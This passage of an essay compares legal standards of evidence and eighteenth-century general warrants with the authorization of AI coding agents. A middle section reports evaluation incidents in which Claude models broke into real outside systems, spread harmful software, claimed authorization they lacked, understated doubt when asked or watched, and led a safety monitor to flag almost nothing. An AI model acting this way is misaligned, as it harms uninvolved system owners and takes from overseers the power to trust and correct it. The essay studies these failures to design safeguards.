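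Smith admits that his standard conflicts with some convictions based on DNA. Police sometimes match a sample from a crime scene to someone in a database who has no other known connection to the crime. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but it wouldn't need a special explanation, so the standard would block a conviction on the match alone. Enoch and colleagues also object that nobody has a good account of what calls for an explanation.

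Ross argues that statistics are sometimes enough, at least in civil cases, because refusing to use them can be unjust to the injured person. He discusses workers who developed mesothelioma, a disease caused by asbestos, after several employers had negligently exposed them to it. A popular medical theory held that a single fiber could cause the disease, and nobody could tell which employer's fiber was responsible. If courts had insisted on evidence that a particular employer had caused the disease, the workers could never have won. British courts eventually made exceptions for them. This is a good argument against a total ban on statistics, but it is weaker in the Blue Bus case, because all of the employers had been negligent, while the Blue Bus Company may have done nothing wrong.

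None of these accounts fits every case, but they suggest useful questions about an agent's evidence. Unlike a jury, an agent can often gather more evidence.

### An agent that relies on the approval rate

Suppose users approved 99 of the last 100 requests to delete an old branch. An agent concludes that this user would approve the next one too, so it deletes the branch without asking. (People often approve requests without reading them, so the record may overstate how many of those deletions anyone wanted, but assume here that it is accurate.)

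The approval rate would be the same even if this branch were the one in 100 that the user wants to keep, so the rate is insensitive in the same way as Blue Bus's market share. Better evidence would be a server record showing that someone has already merged the branch's changes into the main version, a note from the branch's owner, or the user's answer to a question that names the branch.

Smith's test gives a practical reason to prefer such evidence. If the server record is wrong, an engineer can look for the fault and fix it. If the agent relied on the approval rate and was wrong, there may be no fault to find, because one request in 100 is an exception. The incentive argument also applies, since a colleague's "keep" label protects a branch only if the agent checks the label before deleting.

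Past approvals can still be good evidence when they reveal a rule that the user follows. Thomson makes a similar point about hiring. If a company's workforce looks very different from the local population, this suggests that the company intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Likewise, a user who has approved every deletion of a merged branch and refused every deletion of an unmerged one is probably following a rule. Under that rule, the user would approve this deletion if the branch is merged, which the agent still has to check.

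Cohen's point about the 1,000 admission fees matters for agents because they can repeat an inference so easily. Suppose a server holds 200 old branches and the agent knows that exactly one is still in use, but not which. Each branch is 99.5 percent likely to be stale, which is above the 98 percent threshold for an agent with nobody to ask. If the agent deletes all 200, it is certain to destroy someone's work. With the earlier figures of 1 for the benefit of a good deletion and 50 for the harm of a bad one, the net benefit is still 199 − 50 = 149.

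That calculation is reasonable if one person owns all the branches and would accept the trade. It is much less reasonable if the whole team gets a tidier server but one colleague loses a month of work. The agent could probably also have found the branch in use by checking the date of each branch's last change.

A high probability is enough for many actions. A spam filter moves messages because they resemble other spam, and a user who is missing a message can look in the spam folder. Requiring evidence about each message would make the filter pointless. The case for individual evidence is strongest when the action is hard to undo and the loss would fall on someone who did not ask for the action. Ross's workers had no way to get better evidence, but an agent deleting branches usually does.

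### Two agents that are both 95 percent sure

Suppose two agents each think a branch is 95 percent likely to be stale. One has seen only the branch's name. The other has looked up the last change, read the team's discussion of it, and found one ambiguous comment that keeps it from being more certain.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind an estimate its "weight", and the second agent's estimate has more of it. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but it always adds weight. The legal scholar Dale Nance, in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), treats the completeness of the evidence in a trial as a requirement separate from how probable that evidence makes the claim.

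The difference affects what each agent should do next. With the same figures as before, deleting the branch at 95 percent confidence is worth 0.95 − 2.50 = −1.55 on average, so neither agent should do it yet. But the agent that has seen only the name can look up the branch's history. If that lowers the expected value by 0.01 and would settle the question, looking first is worth 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The other agent has already done the easy checks, so it should ask the user. If asking lowers the expected value by 0.1, it is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

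Checking first can be the better choice even when the agent is confident enough to act. At 99 percent confidence, deleting immediately is worth 0.49, but checking first is worth 0.98. An agent that compares its confidence only with the threshold for acting would delete without checking.

Thomson gives an everyday example of how much checking is enough. Someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox. You put some there this morning, so you say yes. If you are wrong, the other person has wasted a short walk. But if a mistake would be terrible, you should get up and look, because burglars might have eaten the chicken. That was possible all along, but it becomes worth checking when more depends on the answer.

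The people who deploy an agent can turn this into a list of required checks for each class of action. For example, before deleting a remote branch, the agent would have to look up its owner, its last change and whether its work has been merged. If any of those facts is missing, the agent stops, however confident it is. This resembles Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's rule that an agent should pause when something specific is missing. There is always one more person to ask, so the list has to end somewhere, sensibly at the point where the next check would be a greater burden than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

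### Whether a model's own confidence can be used

An agent that runs on a language model can state its confidence as a percentage. These percentages are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90 percent of the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence are true. Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and less so afterwards.

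Even good calibration would not be enough. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without ever looking at the sky. An agent could likewise be calibrated by reporting the user's overall approval rate as its confidence in every request, but that confidence would not help identify the requests the user would refuse.

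What a model does when it doesn't know something also matters. A test of factual questions can count how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A low count would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence of how the model would behave as an agent, since a model that admits to not knowing a date may still be overconfident about what its user has authorized.

The best evidence on whether a model's confidence can justify an action comes from incidents in which models stated false beliefs and took actions that affected strangers.

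### When a model says it is only in a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three times a Claude model got into an outside organization's real systems during a security exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let the models reach the real internet.

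In July 2026, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favor carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goals beyond the exercises.

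The models initially had good reason to believe they were in a simulation, because the people running the test had said so. If that was false, something must have gone wrong, and in this case something had. The belief therefore had normic support, but Smith points out that further evidence can remove such support.

Claude Mythos 5 received plenty of further evidence that it was acting on real systems during the incident that worries Anthropic most, in which it released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent were probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only 1 percent of its steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the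 copies were answering a direct question and the original model was not, but the gap is large and suggests that the model could recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently once it had a plan to protect.

Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its models' training environments are simulations, so a model may lean toward concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. If so, the reasoning is the same as in the rodeo case, since the model infers that this task must be simulated because nearly all earlier ones were. That proportion would have been the same whether or not this system was real.

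Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its website was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. The company actually had nothing to do with the exercise, and both facts were consistent with that.

Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the record and asked the model whether it was authorized. In one reply, it gave a 95 percent probability that it was, because taking part in the exercise was the authorization. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered that it did not. Across all such conversations, the model first claimed authorization 75 percent of the time, and it always dropped the claim when asked the second question. That question hints at the right answer, so the reversals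 don't prove that the model knew it all along, but they do show that its 95 percent estimate did not rest on permission from anyone it could name.

Mythos 5's reports of its own doubts were no more reliable. At one point the researchers asked it for the probability that its target was real, and it said 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent, although it had learned nothing new about the target. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

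Even the original 5 percent chance of a mistake was too high. An agent that is 95 percent sure should act only if the harm of a mistake is less than 19 times the benefit of being right, and the benefit of solving an exercise was too small to meet that condition.

A model's high confidence therefore seems a poor reason to let it act, though its doubt is still a good reason to make it stop. A company that follows this rule also has to avoid training the doubt away. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the result much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those exercises was a mistake that probably made the model behave worse.

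A model's certainty can mislead its overseers too. Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the Mythos 5 record. The system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50 percent.

In the incidents, the burden was effectively on strangers to prove that their systems were not part of a test. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. In one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". It abandoned that route in every replay only when the researchers added an outright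 statement that the system was on the public internet. In 22 percent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The agent should have to prove that a system is simulated, because the strangers who may own it don't know that anyone is questioning whether it is real. An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation may break into somebody's business, while the opposite mistake only makes it fail an exercise.

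The agent probably can't meet this burden by inspecting its environment. A good simulation resembles the real internet, so most of what the agent sees would look the same in both. In one of the other incidents, an unreleased research model ran a long series of tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the incident, the model reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time.

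The people running the test should instead provide the evidence by listing the systems that belong to it. None of the four sets of instructions included such a list. With one, the agent would not have to estimate whether an unlisted system is real, because it would have to leave that system alone either way. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down.

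Newer models do better, but such a list is still necessary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic finds this less worrying if the environment was obviously artificial, for example because it contained messages clearly written by an AI. But a correct guess is little reassurance if the model would also have guessed that a real system was simulated, and a simulated test can't rule that out.

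## How general warrants worked and why they were condemned

An agent with a list of the systems it may attack does not have to judge which ones are fair targets. In the eighteenth century, British officials often carried general warrants, which left the choice of targets to them.

Two kinds of general warrant caused most of the trouble. Secretaries of state, who were senior government ministers, issued warrants to find the people behind publications they considered seditious. Customs officers carried writs of assistance, which let them enter any house by day, with a constable or other officer, to look for smuggled goods. The writ was named for its order that everyone else assist the holder.

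| | Writ of assistance | Secretary of state's warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Smuggled goods, wherever they might be | The people behind one publication, and their papers |
| Duration | Until six months after the king's death | One investigation |
| Who could use it | The officer, his deputies and his servants | The four messengers it was addressed to |
| Return | None | The messengers brought prisoners and papers to the minister |

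An officer returns a writ by bringing it back to the court and reporting what he did with it. Without a return, the judges who issued a writ of assistance might never learn how its holder had used it. The writ was a standing permission, a single approval that covered many later actions. The access tokens that one of Anthropic's agents went looking for are similar, since a token often works for whoever finds it until it expires or someone cancels it.

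### The writs of assistance in Boston

King George II died in October 1760, so the customs officers in Massachusetts soon needed new writs. Boston merchants objected, and in February 1761 the colony's Superior Court heard the dispute, known as Paxton's Case after one of the officers. A young lawyer named John Adams, later the second US president, took notes.

Jeremiah Gridley argued for the Crown that Parliament had authorized these writs in 1662 and had later given colonial customs officers the same powers as English ones. In Adams's "Abstract of the Argument", Gridley admits that the writ takes away the common privileges of Englishmen, but says that necessity justifies it. He argues that taxes paid for the fleets and armies that protected everyone, and that if officers could break into a house to catch a thief, they should also be able to break in to collect the revenue.

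James Otis, arguing for the merchants, accepted "special" writs, which an officer could get by swearing that he suspected goods were hidden in a particular house. He objected to the general writ because it lasted indefinitely, nobody had to account for using it, and its holder could pass it on. A customs officer named Pew had signed his writ over to his successor, Ware, so the court never considered whether Ware should have one. When a justice called Ware in for swearing or breaking the Sabbath, Ware waited for the justice to finish, told him he would show him a little of his own power, and searched the justice's house from top to bottom, followed by the constable's.

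The court asked how the writs worked in England, heard the case again in November 1761, and ruled unanimously against Otis and for the customs officers. That December, Chief Justice Thomas Hutchinson wrote his *Draft of a Writ of Assistance*, which let Charles Paxton search places where smuggled goods "are suspected to be concealed". It did not require him to tell anyone why he suspected a place.

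Adams wrote many years later that American independence was born in that courtroom, but the *Editorial Note* in the *Legal Papers of John Adams* treats his later accounts as exaggerated. It also suggests that the writs were less dangerous in England than their wording implies. Senior customs officers there usually wanted the same evidence a justice would have required for an ordinary search warrant, and an officer who searched a house and found nothing had to pay damages. Otis's colleague Oxenbridge Thacher pointed out that the Massachusetts court had less control over customs officers than its English counterpart. The same writ was therefore riskier in Boston, because its text did not include the restraints that limited its use in England.

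### The hunt for the printers of the North Briton

The government did much worse in London. John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, published a weekly paper called the *North Briton* that mocked the king's ministers. Three days after No. 45 appeared in April 1763, Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered four messengers to find its "authors, printers and publishers", arrest them and seize their papers. He named no suspects and had no sworn evidence against anyone.

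The messengers decided on thin evidence that the printer was Dryden Leach (Donohue 2016, *The Original Fourth Amendment*). An informant had said that the paper's author had been seen going into Leach's house and that Leach generally printed the *North Briton*. The messengers found freshly printed copies of the first two issues there, but after Leach had spent four days in custody, Halifax saw him, concluded that he had not printed the pamphlet, and let him go.

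The messengers also searched Wilkes's house. Unsure whether to take all his manuscripts, they sent to Halifax for instructions, and Halifax told them to take everything. Asking first did not protect Wilkes, because Halifax was the minister who wanted the papers. A locksmith opened the drawers, and the messengers put the papers in a sack along with Wilkes's pocketbook.

In *Huckle v. Money* (1763), one of Leach's workmen sued in the Court of Common Pleas over his arrest. The messengers had held him for about six hours and treated him well. Chief Justice Charles Pratt thought £20 might have covered the injury, but the jury awarded £300, or about £60,000 in 2021 money. Pratt refused a new trial. He said that entering a man's house under a nameless warrant to look for evidence was "worse than the Spanish Inquisition".

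Wilkes had also sued Robert Wood, the official who had overseen the search of his house, and *Wilkes v. Wood* came to trial in the Court of Common Pleas that December. Pratt told the jury that the government was claiming a power for messengers to "search wherever their suspicions may chance to fall", and that this power could affect the person and property of everyone in the kingdom. The jury took about half an hour to award Wilkes £1,000.

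Leach won £400 from another jury, and the messengers appealed. The government's lawyers argued that secretaries of state had issued such warrants since the Revolution of 1688. In *Money v. Leach* (King's Bench, 1765), Lord Mansfield replied that one office's habit was not a general custom. He thought the form of the warrant had probably come from an old statute, and that officials had kept copying it after the statute expired. He also held that "the magistrate ought to judge" the evidence, not the officer.

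All four judges considered the warrant illegal, but the case ended on a narrower point. The messengers' side conceded that they had not followed the warrant, because it covered the printer of No. 45 and Leach was not the printer.

### A warrant that named the man but not the papers

John Entick's case shows that naming the suspect does not make a warrant specific enough. In October 1762 a bookseller, Jonathan Scott, signed a statement that Entick helped write the *Monitor*, another weekly critical of the government. Halifax then ordered four messengers to arrest Entick and bring him in "together with his books and papers". The warrant named Entick and the issues he was supposed to have written, but it did not specify which of his papers the messengers could take. They searched his house for four hours and held him for six days.

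A jury set damages at £300, to be paid if the search was found unlawful. In 1765 Pratt, by then Lord Camden, ruled in *Entick v. Carrington* in the Court of Common Pleas that the search was unlawful.

Camden read this warrant as giving the messengers no discretion, because it required them to take every paper in the house. He remarked that a messenger could hardly misbehave except by stealing, since "he cannot take more than all". An instruction can therefore be clear and still far too broad. "Delete everything in this folder" leaves an agent nothing to interpret, but the folder may hold the only copy of something.

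Camden contrasted the search of Entick's papers with a search for stolen goods. The owner of stolen goods had to swear that they were in a particular place, go along to identify them, and was liable for trespass if they were not there. In Entick's case, nobody had to show that he possessed any criminal papers, and nobody separated the relevant papers from the rest. There was also no independent witness, so Entick could not have proved it if a messenger had pocketed a banknote.

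Camden may never have said the best-known line in the printed judgment, "If it is law, it will be found in our books." The printed version first appeared in 1781, and Lincoln's Inn, the London lawyers' society, notes that two earlier manuscript reports omit the line. In *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*, Burset and Arvind (2022) published a manuscript that they consider more reliable than the other reports. The objection does not depend on that line, because Mansfield had also pointed out in Leach's case that no act of Parliament authorized the warrant.

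The House of Commons rejected motions against general warrants in 1764 and 1765, partly because the lawsuits were still going on. On April 22, 1766, it declared the seizure of papers in libel cases illegal and condemned the use of general warrants in those cases. Three days later it declared general warrants illegal everywhere, except where an act of Parliament allowed them. That exception allowed for writs of assistance, and in 1767 Parliament confirmed that the high courts in the colonies could issue them.

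### Five complaints and the rules that answer them

Critics of these warrants made at least five different complaints. A warrant could be open to one complaint but not another, and each complaint needs its own remedy.

| Complaint | A clear example | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The warrant did not say whom or what | The *North Briton* warrant named nobody, and Entick's specified no papers | Particularity |
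| Nobody had sworn to any evidence | Halifax had no charge before him when he signed the *North Briton* warrant | Probable cause, supported by oath |
| The officer judged his own suspicions | The messengers picked Leach | A magistrate decides beforehand |
| Nobody listed what the officers took | Wilkes could not say which papers were missing | An inventory, returned to the court |
| No law gave the official this power | Halifax relied on his office's past practice | Only legislation can create the power |

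The US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now require officers to list the property they seize and give the list to a judge, although the Fourth Amendment does not mention an inventory. Similarly, if an agent lists the name and last change of every branch before deleting any, a colleague has proof of what is gone and a better chance of restoring it.

The last complaint differs from the others because a statute can resolve it without resolving the other four. Parliament authorized the writs of assistance, but they still named no house and required no oath. Similarly, a company can adopt a written policy that lets an agent delete anything on its servers. The policy gives the agent authority, but it gives no reason to think that a particular deletion is a good idea.

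At least three of the complaints apply to the request to "clean up old branches." The request named no branch, the agent acted on its own suspicion that certain branches were stale, and the user may not have been able to authorize deleting a colleague's work.

### When nobody knows who did it

A serious argument for general warrants was that people who wrote seditious papers had good reason to hide, so a minister might know about a crime but be unable to name a suspect in the warrant. If he waited until he could, the culprit might burn the evidence. In Leach's case, the solicitor general called the secretary of state a sentinel for the public peace, who needed this power to bring offenders to justice. He added that a power does not become illegal because someone might abuse it.

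Leach's lawyer, John Dunning, answered with the example of a murder. If not knowing the culprit were reason enough for a general warrant, a minister could send officers to arrest whoever had committed the murder and leave them to decide who that was. Dunning thought this would lead to great oppression. Such a warrant would also be easiest to justify when the officers knew least, which is when they are most likely to arrest the wrong person.

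Dunning's side seems to me to have the better of this, since not knowing a name prevents an arrest but not an investigation.

 

Officials can question booksellers and buy copies of a paper openly, then take what they learn to a magistrate. Camden similarly said in Entick's case that the government already employed a messenger to buy every libel as it came out, and that a printer who was caught would usually give up the author to save himself. Scott had supplied Entick's name weeks before the search. A warrant can also describe someone without naming him, and the objection in Leach's case was that the warrant neither named nor described anyone. Some culprits will escape during the delay these steps cause.

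Agents often get requests of this kind. A user whose disk is full might say "find whatever is taking up the space and get rid of it", and can't name the file because finding it is part of the job. The agent can look first, then report the file's name, its size and the evidence that nobody needs it, so that the user's approval covers a particular file.

This works less well when looking is itself harmful. Much of Wilkes's complaint was that strangers had been through his private papers, and the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that rummaging is a harm in its own right. An agent that reads everyone's email to find who leaked a document has done much of the damage before it proposes anything. Police face the same difficulty when they ask for the location records of every phone near a crime scene.

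### From Virginia to the High Court

Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 called general warrants "grievous and oppressive". It condemned warrants to search suspected places without evidence of a crime, and warrants to arrest people who were not named or whose offense was not specifically described and supported by evidence. It did not require warrants to describe the things to be seized, so it might have allowed a warrant like Entick's. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, added that requirement by making warrants describe the "persons or things to be seized".

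*Apple and the American Revolution* (Cunningham, 2016) traces the amendment's wording to both sets of cases. Otis had asked for an oath and a particular place, and Pratt had objected to searches with no named offender and no inventory. At Virginia's convention on the new US Constitution, Patrick Henry warned that federal officers might "search, ransack and measure" everything people ate, drank and wore. The amendment went further than the Commons had in 1766, because it prevented Congress from making general warrants valid by passing a law.

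Parliament can still authorize general warrants, but it has to do so explicitly. In *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), a campaign group challenged the British intelligence agencies' use of broad warrants. The High Court went back to Huckle's and Leach's cases, and to Blackstone's statement that the magistrate, not the officer, must judge the ground of suspicion. It held that a 1994 law letting ministers authorize interference with property, which includes hacking computers, did not allow general warrants because Parliament had not clearly said so.

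Agents could use the same default. If a user says "do whatever you need to", the agent should not take this as permission to delete a shared branch or spend a large sum. A user who wants to give it that much freedom can say so.

### Whether the founders also objected to searches without a warrant

Historians agree that the Americans who wrote the Fourth Amendment hated general warrants, but disagree about whether they also meant it to stop officers from searching without a warrant. Its first clause bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" and its second sets out what a warrant must contain, but neither specifies when an officer needs one.

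The law professor Akhil Reed Amar argued in 1994 that the Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable but does not generally require warrants. He pointed to a 1789 law that let naval inspectors search ships without one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly holds that the amendment was meant to stop the government from using warrants to justify overly broad searches. This reading seems to favor an officer with no warrant over one with a vague warrant. Amar replies that a bad warrant could be worse than none because a warrant protected the officer from being sued.

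Donohue argues that the founders objected to both. In her account, "unreasonable" meant contrary to the reason of the common law, which let officers force their way into a home only if they had a specific warrant or were pursuing a known felon. She replies to Amar that a law allowing searches of ships does not show that officers could enter houses the same way.

Thomas Davies, another critic of Amar, takes a position between them. He thinks the founders said little about searches without warrants because officers had so little power to make them. In his view, the founders worried that a future legislature might legalize general warrants and give petty officers that power. Donohue thinks Davies reads the first clause too narrowly, and the historian William Cuddihy has objected that Americans before the Revolution condemned every kind of general house search, not only those made under general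 warrants.

The three English cases cannot settle this, because the messengers had a warrant in all of them, but Donohue's reading fits Camden's view that any entry onto private property is a trespass unless some law excuses it. If Davies's explanation is right, it is a reason not to copy the narrower rule for AI agents. An eighteenth-century constable could do little without a warrant, so controlling warrants controlled most of what he did. But a coding agent usually starts with all the powers of its user's account, so it can delete a shared branch without anyone having given it even vague permission.

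## How specific an authorization must be

If a coding agent starts with every power its user has, its instructions have to set the limits on what it may do. These can be as loose as "clean up old branches" or as specific as a list of 12 branch names. US courts have had to decide how specific a warrant must be, and they leave officers more judgment than the Fourth Amendment's wording might suggest.

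### The warrant that described a house

In 1997, a federal agent named Jeff Groh heard that the owner of a Montana ranch kept grenades, a rocket launcher and an automatic rifle. He listed the weapons in his application for a search warrant, but on the warrant itself, he typed a description of the house in the space for the things to be seized. A magistrate signed the warrant, and officers searched the ranch and found nothing illegal.

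In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that Groh had shown probable cause but held that the warrant was plainly invalid. The list in the application didn't make the warrant valid, because the warrant did not refer to the application and the family had no copy of the application. Nothing on the signed form showed that the magistrate had found good reason to look for each weapon. Five of the nine justices let the family's lawsuit against Groh go ahead.

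An agent makes a similar mistake if it works out a careful plan but only asks the user, "Tidy the repository?" A user who says yes has approved that general request, not the specific steps in the plan, however good the plan was.

The strictest version of the rule comes from *Marron v. United States* (1927). Prohibition agents had a warrant to seize liquor from an illegal San Francisco bar, and they also took a ledger and some bills. The Supreme Court wrote that, on what officers may take, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant". The warrant therefore did not cover the ledger, but the Court let the agents keep it because they had made a lawful arrest on the spot.

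Read literally, that standard would be impossible to meet, since an officer looking for stolen silver spoons still has to decide which spoons are the stolen ones. The Court had already accepted less precision in *Steele v. United States* (1925), holding that a description is good enough if the officer can identify the intended place with reasonable effort.

Sometimes the description turns out to fit two places. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant for the "third floor apartment" of a building where they expected to find one man's drugs. The floor held two apartments, and the officers found heroin in the other one, where Harold Garrison lived, before they noticed the mistake. The Court upheld the search because the officers had made reasonable inquiries beforehand. But it added that they had to stop searching Garrison's apartment as soon as they realized there were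 two.

### Good evidence for a smaller action

Groh had enough evidence but a bad description. An officer who picks a house at random can give its exact address and still have no evidence. Courts therefore check the evidence and the description separately, but they also compare them, because a warrant should be no wider than the evidence behind it. In *Garrison*, the Court repeated an earlier case's example that good reason to think a stolen lawnmower is in the garage doesn't justify searching an upstairs bedroom.

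Likewise, if a server's records show that 12 branches have already been merged into the main version, they give an agent good grounds for deleting those 12 but none for deleting everything older than a year, even if all 12 are that old.

Vague instructions also limit what evidence can achieve. Let a be the probability that the user's request covers remote branches, and s the probability that a given remote branch is stale. If the two are independent, the probability that deleting the branch is right is

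p = a × s.

Suppose "clean up old branches" has a 60 percent chance of covering remote branches. Even if the agent proves that a remote branch is stale, so that s = 1, p is only 0.6. With the earlier figures of 1 for the benefit of a good deletion and 50 for the harm of a bad one, p would have to be at least 0.98 for the agent to act when it can't ask anyone. Deleting the branch is worth 0.6 − 20 = −19.4 on average, while asking the user first is worth 0.5, after subtracting 0.1 for asking. Checking the branch's history further would not raise p, because the remaining doubt is about what the request covers.

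### Everyone near the credit union

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Security footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were in a stated area at a stated time. At the time, Google held location records for hundreds of millions of people who had turned on its Location History feature.

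In the first of the warrant's three steps, Google gave police anonymous records for the 19 users it found within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police then picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each person's movements, including those beyond the 150 meters. Finally, police picked three of the nine, and Google provided their names. A grand jury later charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery.

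This warrant is a hard case because it specified an exact place and time but named no one, and let the police choose whom to look at more closely.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the same technique in *United States v. Smith* (2024). Postal inspectors in Mississippi had gone nine months without identifying the men who robbed a mail driver, then found suspects through a geofence warrant. The court held that geofence warrants are general warrants and that the Fourth Amendment prohibits them altogether.

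The Fifth Circuit's main reason for finding a general warrant was that Google had to search all 592 million accounts to find the few phones near the crime. The government argued that the warrant was limited to one crime, place and time. The court answered that the search was still broad, and that narrow results could not make a general warrant valid afterwards.

The court also cited the law professor Stephen Henderson on what would happen if police needed good evidence only about a group as a whole. A prosecutor could demand the records of every customer of a bank because some of them surely contain evidence of tax fraud. The more customers the bank had, the surer the prosecutor could be. Similarly, an agent can be almost certain that a folder of 10,000 files contains something useless, but that doesn't justify deleting the whole folder.

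The Fifth Circuit still upheld the use of the inspectors' evidence at trial. It found that they had relied on the warrant in good faith, since the technique was new and they had consulted prosecutors. The defendants cited *Groh* to argue that nobody can rely on a general warrant in good faith, but the court distinguished that case because it involved an ordinary search for guns in a house.

Chatrie's case reached the Supreme Court two years later. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supported the government and argued that geofence warrants are not inherently general. He argued that a geofence warrant is particular if its limits on time and area are strict enough, and that Chatrie's warrant met that standard at the first step. He said it was unclear whether the second step was constitutional.

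On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search, because people reasonably expect their phone's location records to be private, even when the records cover only two hours. The Court decided only that question and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit appeals court to decide whether each of the three steps was particular enough and supported by probable cause.

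Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have gone further and held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant provided that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", but it gave no criteria for doing so and did not require them to succeed. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. The records of three of those nine showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Jackson thought the officers should have had to convince a magistrate that there was probable cause for this additional information.

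NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant can be drafted at all. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* says the Supreme Court's decision seems to leave the Fifth Circuit's ban intact. It warns that the argument behind such a ban would also rule out other searches of large databases, such as those for phones that connected to a cell tower near a murder or for people who searched online for a fast-acting poison. The Fourth Circuit had not yet ruled as of October 20, 2026, when Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled argument.

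The Fifth Circuit's objection is hard to apply to agents. A computer cluster may check every running job to list one user's jobs, and the other users lose nothing if the list omits theirs. Treating every such lookup as a general search would stop agents from finding even basic information.

Justice Jackson's objection fits much better. Suppose an agent proposes to list all 200 branches, pick out the stale ones and delete them. A user who approves this plan approves a choice the agent has not yet made. The user could instead supply the criteria at the start, or ask to see the list of stale branches before the agent deletes anything.

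### When a whole class can be approved at once

Courts sometimes approve searches without evidence about each place. San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that inspectors could get one without evidence that his apartment violated the housing code. They only had to show that the inspection met reasonable standards for the area, based on facts such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building and the condition of the neighborhood.

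The Court relaxed the rule for several reasons. Inspectors can't see faulty wiring from the street, so no other method was likely to work. Courts and the public had long accepted such inspections. The inspections also were not meant to find evidence of crime, and they intruded relatively little on privacy.

This is very different from a writ of assistance, because the inspector doesn't choose the apartment. Someone else wrote the standards, and a judge can check whether the apartment meets them.

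The danger of a broad permission depends mostly on how much it leaves to the agent's judgment, so the number of actions it covers is a poor way to measure that danger. A user might tell an agent to delete any branch merged more than 90 days ago, unless it has a "keep" label. This permission might cover thousands of branches over the years, but the agent has almost nothing to decide because the server's records show which branches qualify. If the user instead told the agent to delete the branch it thinks is least useful, the permission would cover only one branch, but the choice would be entirely the agent's.

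Approving a class of actions also requires the actions to be reasonably alike. Deletions of merged branches are alike in that the branch is usually easy to restore, because its changes survive in the main version. Payments to suppliers vary much more, and a standard such as "pay any invoice that looks normal" would leave the agent to decide which invoices are normal.

### What a power of attorney leaves out

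The law of agency fits how most people use AI better than the law of warrants does, because it deals with principals who choose their own agents and want them to be useful.

Under the *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, an agent may take the actions that the principal's words state or imply, and whatever else is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If you ask someone to sell your car, they may show it to buyers and hand over the keys, even though you mentioned neither. They may not lend it to a friend for the weekend, because that doesn't help sell it.

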